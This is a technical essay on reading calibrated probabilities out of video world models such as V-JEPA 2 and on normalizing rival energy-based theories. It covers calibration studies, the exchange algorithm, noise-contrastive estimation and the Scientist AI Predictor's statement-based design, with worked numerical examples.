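V-JEPA was almost perfect at picking the impossible clip from a pair, but much worse at judging a single clip by the same score. The two clips in a pair share a scene, so the scene's contribution to the energy cancels when they are compared, but it doesn't cancel between clips from different scenes. In a smaller set of clips that test whether objects vanish, the average surprise was 0.570 (standard deviation 0.012) for impossible clips and 0.560 (standard deviation 0.016) for possible ones.

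To estimate what rescaling would do with these scores, suppose that both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.014 and are equally common. The correct slope is then 0.010 / 0.014², or about 51. A typical impossible clip, with a surprise of 0.570, would get a 56% probability of being impossible, which is calibrated but only slightly better than chance.

For single clips, the highest surprise in the clip works better than the average because it depends less on how complex the rest of the scene is. With that score, V-JEPA did slightly better than people. But the scores only rank clips, so these results don't show whether any probability is right.

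The advantage over people disappeared on a harder test. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic scenes in which objects are temporarily out of view. The successor model, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for people and 50% for guessing.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports a case that no single slope can fit. The researchers rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is possible only when the platform is there. V-JEPA 2 had a larger average prediction error for stopping in both settings, so a larger error indicated an impossible event over the hole but a possible one on the platform.

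They then fitted one threshold on 24 separate scenes and applied it to 256 new ones. The threshold correctly classified 81% of the clips over the hole but only 27% of those on the platform, and it flagged about 69% of the clips showing possible events as impossible. A positive slope would be wrong for the clips on the platform, and a negative slope would be wrong for those over the hole.

An answer network can use the whole representation instead of the error alone. Hristov and his co-authors trained a linear network, which computes a single weighted sum, on V-JEPA 2's representations of *IntPhys 2* clips. It was right 58% of the time on new scenes. The form of the network seems to matter a great deal. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that, on frozen V-JEPA 2 representations, a linear network scored 41% and one that can relate different moments of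 the video scored 78%. The reported scores are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only about 51 clips. Each score's standard error would then be six or seven points, much smaller than the gap between the two networks.

### Question answering with V-JEPA 2 and its relatives

Several systems connect a world model of this kind to a language model so users can ask questions in words. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one trained on 88.5 million image-text and video-text pairs. That system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a benchmark of questions about short videos.

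The same work includes a test closer to forecasting. From video of people cooking, V-JEPA 2 predicts the representation of a frame one second ahead, and an answer network uses it to predict the next action. The right action was among the network's top five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The network's training used *focal loss*, which distorts probabilities because it gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. In a yes-or-no version with the common exponent of 2, a network minimizes its average loss by answering q = 0.69 for an event that happens 90% of the time.

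*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that predicts an embedding of the answer, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning. The network then picks the candidate answer whose embedding is nearest to its prediction. It scored 85.7% on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture.

The distances could in principle yield probabilities. VL-JEPA's training makes each prediction more similar to the right answer than to the other answers in the same batch. In theory, the similarity scores that minimize this loss equal log(P(answer | video and question) / P(answer)) plus a constant. The score for "yes" minus the score for "no" would then equal the log-odds of "yes" given the video and question, minus the log-odds of "yes" among all training answers. Adding a fixed offset could correct for the second term.

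However, these evaluations measure accuracy or recall, not calibration. The same is true of *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which trains only a small network between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model. The results show that people can ask such models questions in words, but not whether answers given a 70% probability would be correct about 70% of the time.

### A frozen world model with measured calibration

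Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Uncertainty from Frozen World Models for Visual Planning*, measured calibration for simulated robots. Their world model makes one prediction for each possible action, with no indication of how likely it is to be right. They trained a second network to turn that prediction into a probability for every place in the image where a given point on an object might end up. They used log loss, extended to many possible places, and then fitted a temperature. Software that follows points through recorded video supplied the outcomes, so nobody had to answer questions by hand.

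In one task, a robot arm has to lift a block. Yin and colleagues ran 5,117 action sequences in the simulator and compared the outcomes with the predicted probability of lifting, averaged over ten points on the block. The share of sequences that lifted the block rose steadily with the prediction, from 3% when the prediction was below 0.02 to 91% when it was at least 0.98.

This is good evidence that the method can work on a frozen model that contains no probabilities. But the error at the top of the scale matters for a guardrail. Where the network implied at most a 2% risk of failure, the actual failure rate was 9%.

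The probabilities also improved the robot's choices. In one example, the network assigned a probability of 0.997 to positions where the block is lifted for one grasp, and 0.624 for another grasp, which failed. A network trained with absolute error to predict a single position gave nearly the same position for both. Over 102 attempts, the robot succeeded 86.3% of the time with the full probabilities and 59.8% with single positions.

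### Evidence from language models

There is much more evidence on calibration for language models. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the models of the time were poorly calibrated on questions with several possible answers, and that further training and rescaling each improved their calibration without reducing accuracy.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues gave a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Their 52-billion-parameter model gave well-calibrated probabilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. Models trained further on human feedback were poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. This temperature divides the log-odds of a true-or-false answer by 2.5, so 99% becomes 86%.

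In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied the calibration of a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer. A model can express the same answer as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of one wording is not very informative. They applied the counting method to text instead of videos by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

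More than 650 experiments tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of mathematical and factual questions. *Base models*, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even at small sizes. Models trained further to follow instructions were typically overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the calibration of three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with log loss. Both were better calibrated than the third version, which was trained on preferences between answers using a different kind of loss.

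Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of the samples.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by considering which mistakes training on log loss would remove. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to a group of answers that is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every text in that group would reduce its average loss by about 0.023 per question. Training should find such an easy improvement if the model can predict, before its first word, how its answers are likely to divide among the groups. A model that has to reason before answering can't predict this. In a test on Qwen2.5 models, calibration was better when a small add-on could easily learn to predict the division.

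The result is encouraging for models that predict whole sequences, because the loss covered irrelevant wording as well as the answer. But a short text contains far less irrelevant detail than a video. The experiments also measured confidence in a model's leading answer to an open question, not the probability of an arbitrary statement.

Developers have started to train models for calibration at the level of meaning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes one reward for correct answers and another that makes agreement among a model's sampled answers a better predictor of whether they are correct.

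### Questions that never resolve

An answer network learns from known outcomes, but the outcomes of some propositions are never observed. If an inspector closes a bridge, nobody finds out whether it would have collapsed the next day. The network still outputs a probability for such a case, but relying on it means assuming that unresolved cases are like resolved ones.

The actions with known outcomes are often not representative of all the actions that were planned. Suppose that operators plan 100 crane lifts. Fifty use sound cables, which fail 2% of the time, and 50 use worn cables, which fail 40% of the time. The operators notice the wear in 40 cases and cancel those lifts. Among the 60 lifts that go ahead, we expect 1 + 4 = 5 failures, or about 8%. If all 100 had gone ahead, we would expect 21 failures, or 21%. If the representation doesn't show the wear, the network learns to predict about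 8%. A guardrail creates the same problem, since nobody observes the outcomes of the actions it blocks.

Questions that take a long time to resolve cause a different distortion. Suppose we ask whether each of 1,000 new bridges will collapse within 50 years. After five years, three have collapsed and the other 997 are still open questions, so every resolved case is a "yes". A network trained only on resolved cases would learn to answer 100%. Asking about collapse within five years would give all 1,000 bridges an answer, but the network would then learn the probability of collapse within five years instead of 50.

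### New kinds of question and new conditions

The cooking network in *V-JEPA 2* has no output for actions outside its fixed list. A system that takes questions in words will answer any question, but it may not use the information in the world model.

*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows this with questions about speed. Each test video contains two copies of a clip, and the question is whether one copy plays faster than the other, slower, or at the same speed, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A linear network using V-JEPA's frozen representations answered 86.7% of the 540 questions correctly. A language model connected to the same representations and trained on ordinary captions and questions answered 33.7% correctly.

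They then reversed, mirrored or re-timed existing clips and added questions whose answers they knew from those edits. These questions made up about 6% of the training examples, and accuracy on the speed questions rose to 92.8%, even though the test used speed ratios that were not in the training data. With SigLIP, an encoder that processes each frame separately, the same additions left accuracy near 35% at that stage of training, so the new questions helped only when the representation made the answer easy to extract.

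Editing videos is an easy way to produce questions with known answers, but it works only for propositions whose answer is known from the edit. Playing a clip backwards, for example, doesn't show whether a bridge would hold. Sampling futures has an advantage here because it requires no past outcomes for a new proposition, only a way to judge whether the proposition is true in each sampled video.

The frequency of each answer in artificial questions is also artificial. Kim and his co-authors balance the answers so that a scene gives no clue to which one is right. An answer network trained on equal numbers of failures and successes will greatly overestimate the probability of failure where failures are rare. If it outputs 90% and only 1% of real cases fail, multiplying the odds of 9 to 1 by 1/99 gives a corrected probability of about 8%. This correction requires knowing the real failure rate,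 and it assumes that failures and successes each look the same as they did in training.

The appearance of the input can change too. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) found that a frozen V-JEPA 2 with a trained answer network was more accurate on partly hidden scenes than two fully retrained video models. This is a good sign for the representation, but calibration can still get worse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while the stated confidence stays at 90%, the network is overconfident by ten percentage points.

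Yin and colleagues faced another shift, from real frames to the world model's imperfect predictions. A network trained on real frames had an average log loss of 1.75 on predicted frames, compared with 1.45 for a network trained on predicted frames. They also checked the actions that the planner considered, since a planner might favour actions whose chances the network overestimates. The areas meant to contain the true position 90% of the time did so 89% to 92% of the time in the front camera's view and 83% to 89% of the time in the side view.

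### Where the probability comes from

An answer network learns its probabilities from the answered questions. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the world model made one prediction per action, and the answer network learned from recorded outcomes how often such predictions were right. If the same predictions had been wrong twice as often in the recordings, the network would have learned different probabilities from the same frozen world model.

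The world model determines which situations the network can tell apart. With a worse world model, the answers could still be calibrated, but they would move closer to the overall frequency of "yes", like the 50% for every bridge. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that the energies are right, or even that the network uses the video, because a network that always gives the overall frequency is also calibrated.

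One way to detect this is to change the video and keep the question. Before Kim and his co-authors added their new questions, the language model gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that state their confidence after reasoning about an image. When the researchers varied the reasoning, the original model's stated confidence in its reading of the image barely changed in 64–73% of cases. After training for calibration, that share rose to 70–79%, so the stated confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

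Rescaling an energy gap relies more on the world model. If the slope is positive, the energies alone determine which of two cases gets the higher probability, and the recorded outcomes determine only how high each probability is.

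## Weighing rival theories whose predictions are not normalized

The methods described so far take one world model as given. But several models may fit the recorded data about equally well and still disagree about whether a bridge will hold, and picking one of them hides the disagreement. A more cautious system averages over *theories*. A theory is one complete account of how situations develop, such as a world model with all its settings fixed. The rule for averaging is

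P(yes | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(yes | theory, data)

where the sum covers all the theories under consideration. P(theory | data) is the theory's posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the theory's prior probability multiplied by its *likelihood*, which is the probability that the theory gave to the data.

For an energy-based theory, the likelihood is the weight of the data divided by the theory's own partition function Z. Suppose theories A and B have equal prior probabilities.

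| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the data | 2 | 1 |
| Partition function Z | 10 | 2 |
| Probability of the data | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share according to the raw weights | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Correct posterior probability | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| P(yes) under the theory | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The raw weights give an average answer of 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1 = 0.63. The correct average is 0.29 × 0.9 + 0.71 × 0.1 = 0.33. So although the sum over all possible observations cancels in a yes-or-no answer under one theory, a system needs that sum to compare theories.

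More data make the error worse. After ten independent observations like this one, the raw weights favour A by 1,024 to 1, while the correct odds favour B by about 9,500 to 1.

### What raw weights can and cannot settle

Subtracting 2.3 from all of A's energies changes none of A's predictions. At β = 1, though, it multiplies all of A's weights by 10, raising the data's weight to 20 and Z to 100. The raw weights would then give A a share of 95%, while the correct posterior is still 29%.

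In the extreme case, a world model computes the same representation for every video. Its prediction error is always zero, so every video gets a weight of 1, the highest a squared error allows. No rival can beat this model on raw weight, even though it has learned nothing. But its Z is the number of possible videos, so it gives any particular recording a tiny probability.

Comparing raw weights is fair when the theories have the same Z. For example, suppose two theories predict where a ball will land, both use the squared distance in metres as the energy, and β is the same for both. Each theory then describes a bell curve of the same width, centred on its own prediction, so the theory with the smaller error should get more weight. This doesn't apply to two world models that measure their errors in separately learned representations.

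Even a single energy function gives rival theories if its temperature is unknown. In the falling-glass example, the whole glass has an energy of 0, so its weight is 1 at every β, but its probability is 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.80 at β = 3. Seeing one glass survive therefore favors β = 3 over β = 1 by a factor of about 12, even though the raw weights are equal.

| Question | Is Z needed? |
|---|---|
| Which of two futures is more likely under theory A? | No |
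| How probable is "yes" under theory A? | No, the ratio of its two totals is enough |
| Does theory A or theory B explain the recordings better? | Yes, for both theories |
| Which temperature fits the recordings best? | Yes, at each temperature |
| How probable is "yes" if either theory may be right? | Yes, for both theories |

The normalization only needs to cover what the theories predict. LeCun and Huang's advice not to normalize over the input therefore still holds, but comparing theories that predict video requires summing over possible videos.

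We can avoid that sum by judging theories only by their answers to resolved questions. Suppose A and B start with equal priors and the question in the table resolves as "no". The likelihoods are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, so B's posterior is 0.9, and the average answer to the next such question is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. However, the recordings no longer count as evidence. Two theories that gave the same answers to all past questions would keep equal weights, even if one of them had predicted the videos far better.

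### A second constant, one level up

A theory's posterior probability is its prior times its likelihood, divided by P(data). Statisticians call P(data) the *evidence*, and it is the sum of prior times likelihood over all theories. For theories A and B, the evidence is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, but real collections of theories can be far too large to sum over. There are about 4.2 × 10^18 ways to connect just ten variables by causal arrows without forming a loop. The evidence is therefore intractable for a Bayesian system such as the proposed Scientist AI, even if each of its theories is normalized.

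Prior times likelihood is itself an unscaled weight, so we can give each theory an energy:

energy(theory) = −log prior − log weight(data) + log Z(theory)

If the theory is normalized, the last term is zero and the energy is easy to compute. A Markov chain or a GFlowNet can then sample theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. If the theory is energy-based, we can't compute the energy of even that one theory without knowing its Z.

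*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay, 2012; first appeared in 2006) named this problem "doubly intractable". A Markov chain reaches exactly the right proportions only after infinitely many steps, and here each step also requires an infeasible computation. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) traces the name to two nested normalizing constants, the partition function inside the likelihood and the evidence outside it.

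### The exchange algorithm

A Markov chain over theories proposes a move from the current theory to another one and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posteriors. The evidence is the same for both theories, so it cancels, but the two partition functions don't. The *exchange algorithm* of Murray and colleagues removes them with simulated data. After proposing a theory, the program simulates a dataset x from it, as large as the real one, and computes

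r = [prior(new) × w_new(data) × w_old(x)] / [prior(old) × w_old(data) × w_new(x)]

Here w_old and w_new are the weights under the current and the proposed theory. The program always moves if r is at least 1, and otherwise moves with probability r. (This assumes that each proposal is as likely as its reverse.)

The formula compares the current pairing, in which the old theory has the real data and the new theory has the simulated data, with the proposed swap. Each theory contributes one weight to the numerator and one to the denominator, so its normalizing constant Z cancels and the program never has to compute it.

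Theories A and B show that this gives the right answer. Suppose that only two observations are possible, the recorded one and one alternative.

| | Weight of the recorded observation | Weight of the alternative | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Theory B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the chain is at A and proposes B, it simulates an observation from B. If the result is the recorded observation, r = (1/2) × (2/1) = 1. If it is the alternative, r = (1/2) × (8/1) = 4. The chain therefore always moves to B.

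When the chain is at B and proposes A, the simulation from A gives the recorded observation 20% of the time, which makes r = (2/1) × (1/2) = 1. It gives the alternative 80% of the time, which makes r = (2/1) × (1/8) = 0.25. The chain therefore moves to A with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. In the long run, moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 0.4/1.4 = 0.29 of its time at A, which is the correct posterior probability.

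When x comes from B, the ratio w_A(x)/w_B(x) is 2 or 8 with equal probability, so its average is 5, which is Z_A/Z_B. The algorithm thus uses a very noisy, single-sample estimate of the ratio of the constants. Murray and colleagues prove that the long-run proportions are still exact.

### The cost of exact simulation

The proof requires x to be an exact sample from the proposed theory, but the end point of an ordinary Markov chain is only an approximate sample. Exact sampling methods exist for some models, but they typically follow whole sets of states through a random and possibly large number of steps. Murray and colleagues tested their algorithm on an Ising model with a 10-by-30 grid of spins, where it was more efficient than the one earlier method of this kind. They also conjecture that no practical Markov chain gives the correct posterior for such models in general.

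Autoregressive models are easy to simulate exactly, but they are already normalized, so they have no unknown constant to remove.

Exact simulation is impossible or requires too much computation for most models of interest, according to *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, a review by Haran, Kang and Park (2026). The usual substitute is *double Metropolis-Hastings*, which takes x from the end of a second, inner Markov chain. *Evidence and Bayes factor estimation for Gibbs random fields* (2013) describes this shortcut as a pragmatic alternative.

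An inner chain that is too short can bias the result. If it starts at the recorded observation and never leaves, r is 1 in both directions, A and B each get a share of 0.5, and the average answer is 0.5. The program then returns the prior regardless of the data. Running the outer chain for longer doesn't help, because the error is in every step.

Haran and colleagues compared several methods on three problems and, where they could, checked the samples with a diagnostic based on the slope and curvature of the posterior.

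| Problem | Unknown parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-by-30 grid of cells in four colours | 1 | Double Metropolis-Hastings needed at least 100 inner updates per step |
| Marriages among 16 Florentine families | 2 | Three inner updates were enough, and the run took 1.6 minutes |
| Answers of 316 people to 12 questions about verbal aggression | 78 | The diagnostic was too expensive to compute |

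On the grid, the fastest acceptable method took 2.4 minutes. It estimated the likelihood at only 20 parameter values and interpolated the rest. On the marriage data, variational Bayes, a fast approximation, scored 956 on the diagnostic, where anything above 11.34 indicates poor samples. For the questionnaire, the researchers chose the length of the inner chain by a rule of thumb.

Another approach is to train a neural network on simulated datasets so that it outputs a posterior directly. *A Scalable Exponential Random Graph Model* (2025) does this for graphs with 90 nodes, summarizing each graph with three statistics. A graph of that size has 4,005 possible links, while the one-second video clip discussed earlier has 65,536 pixels.

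All of these problems involve finding the parameters of one family of theories. To compare two families, we need the evidence for each, which is its likelihood averaged over all of its parameter values. The posterior odds are the ratio of the two evidences times the ratio of the priors, as *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) explains. *Bayesian model comparison with un-normalised likelihoods* (Everitt, Johansen and colleagues, 2015) noted that this comparison remained difficult in general, even though exact or nearly exact methods for sampling the parameters had become available.

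### Data or noise?

*Noise-contrastive estimation*, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, turns the search for Z into a yes-or-no question. A developer mixes real observations with artificial ones from a known distribution q, called the noise, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, the probability that an observation x is real is

P(real | x) = (w(x)/Z) / (w(x)/Z + q(x))

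The method treats Z as one more number to adjust during training, and it can fit the energies at the same time.

Suppose theory A generates 100 observations, of which 20 match the recorded observation and 80 are the alternative. The noise adds 50 of each. The alternative then appears 130 times, and 80 of those, or 62%, come from theory A. With Z = 10 the formula gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), which is also 62%, but with Z = 5 it gives 76%. Training with log loss therefore settles at Z = 10, where the predicted probability matches the actual fraction.

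In ordinary likelihood training, an adjustable Z would shrink towards zero, because a smaller Z makes all the data look more probable. The noise prevents this, since a Z that is too small also makes the noise look like real data. Martino shows that, for fixed energies, the method is equivalent to the optimal version of bridge sampling.

The argument assumes that the real observations come from the theory in question, which can't be true of every rival theory. Suppose that half of the real observations are of each kind. With A's energies fixed, the loss is then lowest at Z = 8. The resulting probabilities, 2/8 and 8/8, add up to 1.25, so A is scored too favorably. Replacing the real observations with samples simulated from A would give the correct value of Z, which is 10, but simulation is the computationally demanding step that the method was meant to avoid.

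In *Contrastive Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models*, Sonobe, Sugasawa and colleagues (2026) use the same classification task to get a joint posterior over the parameters and Z, instead of a single best estimate. Their method doesn't simulate from the model at each step, and for a broad class of models each update draws from standard distributions. They prove that the posterior concentrates around the right values as data accumulate. They applied the method to the changing timing of events and to networks of interacting angles, both much simpler than video.

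### When the classification is too easy

Training the classifier reveals little about Z if data and noise are easy to tell apart. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the "density-chasm" problem. They found that estimates become unreliable when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between data and noise exceeds about 20 nats. This divergence is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over the data, where p and q are the distributions of the data and the noise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

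At a divergence of 20 nats, a typical observation is about 500 million times as probable under the data distribution as under the noise. Doubling Z changes the classifier's log loss on such an observation by only about two billionths, so training gets almost no signal about Z. In high dimensions, the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats. If each pixel of a 64-by-64 image independently contributed 0.01 nats, the total would be 41.

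Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy. Rhodes and colleagues tried to distinguish a very narrow bell curve from one a million times as wide, with only one parameter to estimate. With 10,000 samples the estimate was far from the truth, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

The optimization can fail even with unlimited data. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, studied data and noise drawn from two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance R apart. Training starts from a loss of 0.69 and has to get close to the minimum of roughly exp(−R²/8), or 0.000004 for R = 10. The loss is so flat near the minimum that ordinary gradient descent needs exponentially many steps. They prove that a different loss, with steps of a fixed length, solves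 this for a broad class of distributions, though numerical problems may remain when the data and the noise are far apart.

Noise that resembles the data can help, but Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data isn't always enough. Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) show in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* that the difficulty of estimation with such noise can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for very simple data.

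Rhodes and colleagues instead divide the gap into small steps. They blend real observations with increasing proportions of noise, train a classifier to estimate the density ratio between each pair of neighbouring mixtures, and multiply the ratios. Estimating a bridge's risk of collapse in stages works on the same principle. In tests on a related quantity, the method accurately estimated values above 30 nats, which had been an unsolved problem.

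### Normalized energies for images

A newer approach gets the normalizing constant from noise whose distribution is known exactly. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, train one energy function on images with every amount of added noise, from none to so much that the image is almost pure Gaussian noise. Training fits the slope of the energy with respect to the image, as in ordinary score matching, and also the rate at which the energy changes with the amount of noise. Fitting that rate keeps the constant the same at every noise level, so the value found for almost pure noise also applies to clean images.

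On images of 64 by 64 pixels, Guth and colleagues' model had an average log loss of 3.36 bits per dimension. TarFlow, a model normalized by construction, reached 2.99, and PixelCNN, an older autoregressive model, reached 3.57. They caution that differences in preparing the images and computing the loss can shift these figures by 0.5 or more. Two of their networks, trained on separate sets of images, gave almost identical probabilities to the same image, which suggests the estimates are at least reproducible.

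In *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) used an extension of this method to choose between rival hypotheses. They added noise to a square in the middle of an image and used the model to infer the square's size and the noise's strength. Each combination of size and strength was one hypothesis, and all had equal priors. Both were identified accurately using the model's normalized energies. A model trained without the part that keeps the constants consistent failed.

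This is direct evidence that the problem in the two-theory example occurs with real images and that training can fix it. However, the hypotheses in this test differed only in the noise, and a single network scored them all, so an error in the overall constant would cancel, which it would not do with separately trained theories. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so if one theory's log Z were off by 0.01 bits per number, the error for a single image would be 123 bits, which changes the odds between the theories by a factor of about 10^37. The average would then be practically identical to one theory's answer, possibly the wrong one.

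Theories that are normalized by construction don't have this source of error, so a system that uses them only has to estimate the sum over theories.

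## How the Scientist AI Predictor assigns probabilities to statements

The Predictor in the proposed Scientist AI estimates the probability that a statement is true by averaging over many theories. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might output 0.05. LawZero is the research organization that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build the system.

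A language model also computes probabilities, but for words. These probabilities depend on what people tend to write, which may differ from what is true.

### Theories and simulated questions

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a world model that generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. A second component, the *inference machine*, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the answer's probability averaged over the theories. A theory's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so ten extra bits make its prior about a thousand times smaller.

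Exact probabilities can be infeasible to compute even under a single theory. A theory may give the probability that rain makes the grass wet, but computing the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires adding up all the other ways the grass could have become wet. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training the inference machine, a neural network, on cases simulated from the theories.

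Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, that rain wets the grass 90% of the time, and that something else wets it on 10% of rainless days. Among 1,000 simulated days, about 180 will have rain and wet grass, and about 80 will have wet grass without rain. A network trained with log loss to answer "Did it rain?" on the days with wet grass learns to answer 180/260, or about 69%. The network doesn't need a list of the other causes, because the simulation already includes their effects at the right rate.

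The same method works for rival theories if the program draws a theory before simulating each case. In the earlier example, theory A had a posterior probability of 0.29 and theory B had 0.71. The chance of "yes" was 90% under A and 10% under B. A network trained on cases simulated from both theories, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, learns the correct average, 33%.

Simulation can supply unlimited questions with known outcomes, including questions that would never resolve in reality. Bengio and colleagues argue that it also reduces the need for real data, because a theory can be far simpler than the computations needed to use it. For example, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network. However, a network trained on simulations reproduces any mistakes in the theories behind them, and those theories have to be easy to simulate, which energy-based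 models generally are not.

### Statements instead of futures

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues set out the design again in terms of statements. A statement is valid if it is true or false of the world. "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" is valid, but "Hello!" on its own is not. Each valid statement corresponds to a *statement-variable*, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Predictor is a function Q(y | x) that gives the probability that y is true, assuming x is true. Both x and y can combine several statements using "and" and "not".

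As with the answer network, the probability of "no" is whatever remains, although asking separately about "not y" could produce a conflicting number.

The training data also consist of statements. A process called *contextualization* treats direct measurements, proven results and the outputs of computer programs as facts. It turns everything else into a *communication act*, a record of who said what and when. "The inspector wrote on 3 May that the cables are sound" can enter the data as true, while "The cables are sound" remains an unobserved, or latent, statement whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

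The target for Q is the posterior P_n, obtained by updating a prior with all n records. A theory here is a program that computes the truth of each statement from a few other statements and some random bits. The random bits have known probabilities that add to one, so the theory is normalized by construction.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a probability estimator and a hypothesis generator. The world model is harder to locate in this version because the causal model is at first only implicit in the estimator. The generator then makes explicit the parts that are relevant to a question.

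### A training target without a formula

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that measures how far a Predictor is from the posterior. J must be zero if the Predictor's probability Q(y | x) equals the posterior P_n(y | x) for every query, and greater than zero otherwise, so the only correct end point of training is a Predictor that matches the posterior on every query.

Log loss on the recorded data does not meet this requirement. Suppose engineers have built one bridge of a new type, and it held. A network that gives every such bridge a 100% chance of holding has the lowest possible loss on that record. But if every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the next bridge holds is 2/3. The squared difference (Q − 2/3)² would be a suitable objective for this one question, but we can't write it down without already knowing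 the posterior.

The GFlowNet condition described earlier avoids this circularity for theories. In this example, the condition is S × π(theory) = prior × likelihood, and the right-hand side is 0.10 for theory A and 0.25 for theory B. The only solution is S = 0.35, with π equal to the posterior probabilities. A loss that penalizes any difference between the two sides is therefore zero only at the posterior, and it can be calculated without knowing the posterior first.

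In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to this family of methods as evidence that suitable objectives exist. They added that researchers had tried these methods only on specialized theories, which were short enough for networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems to generate. The 2026 paper does not specify J for arbitrary statements in ordinary language, and it gives requirements for contextualization but no complete algorithm.

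One of those conditions is that training must not reward or select a Predictor for the consequences of its answers, because this could teach it to steer events. For example, developers may not choose between versions by comparing the errors each made after deployment, though they may add the outcomes to the data for a later training run. Fitting a temperature to the outcomes of the Predictor's own published forecasts seems to break the same rule.

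### Next words from yes-or-no answers

A Predictor of statements can also be used as a language model. Suppose a newspaper headline starts with "The bridge", and the next word is "holds", "collapses" or "reopens". The statement "The headline starts with 'The bridge holds'" is equivalent to a vast number of statements joined with "or", one for each possible complete headline that starts that way.

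Asking the Predictor about each of the three words might give 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Exactly one of the three statements is true, so if the Predictor matches the posterior, these numbers add to one and are the next-word probabilities. An imperfect Predictor might return 0.33, 0.66 and 0.11 instead. Dividing each by their sum, 1.1, gives 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 again. The sum runs only over the vocabulary, not over all possible headlines.

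Bengio and colleagues use this construction to argue that their format keeps all of a language model's expressive power. The argument concerns what a well-trained Predictor could do in principle, and they say they have not tested whether current training methods achieve it.

This flexibility means some answers will have to be approximate. People can ask the Predictor about the end of a sequence as well as its next word, and Pachet and Roy showed that such questions can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Unless there is a fast way to count those solutions, no Predictor limited to a modest amount of computation can match the posterior on every query.

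### Where the intractable sum went

Answering a question exactly would require summing over every combination of truth values for the latent statements, which Bengio and colleagues agree is intractable. Their Predictor can answer directly, in one pass through its network. It can also work more slowly with a second network, the *Explainer*, which proposes a few latent statements for the Predictor to average over.

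Suppose the question is whether a bridge will carry a truck, and the context is an inspector's report that the cables are sound. The Explainer must list any claim that somebody made as a statement that could be true or false, so it lists "The cables are sound". It adds "The truck is overloaded". The Predictor gives the first statement a probability of 0.9, and the second a probability of 0.2 whether or not the first is true. It then estimates the chance that the bridge holds for each of the four combinations of true and false.

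| Cables | Truck | Probability of the case | Chance that the bridge holds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Normal | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.713 |
| Sound | Overloaded | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.171 |
| Corroded | Normal | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.064 |
| Corroded | Overloaded | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

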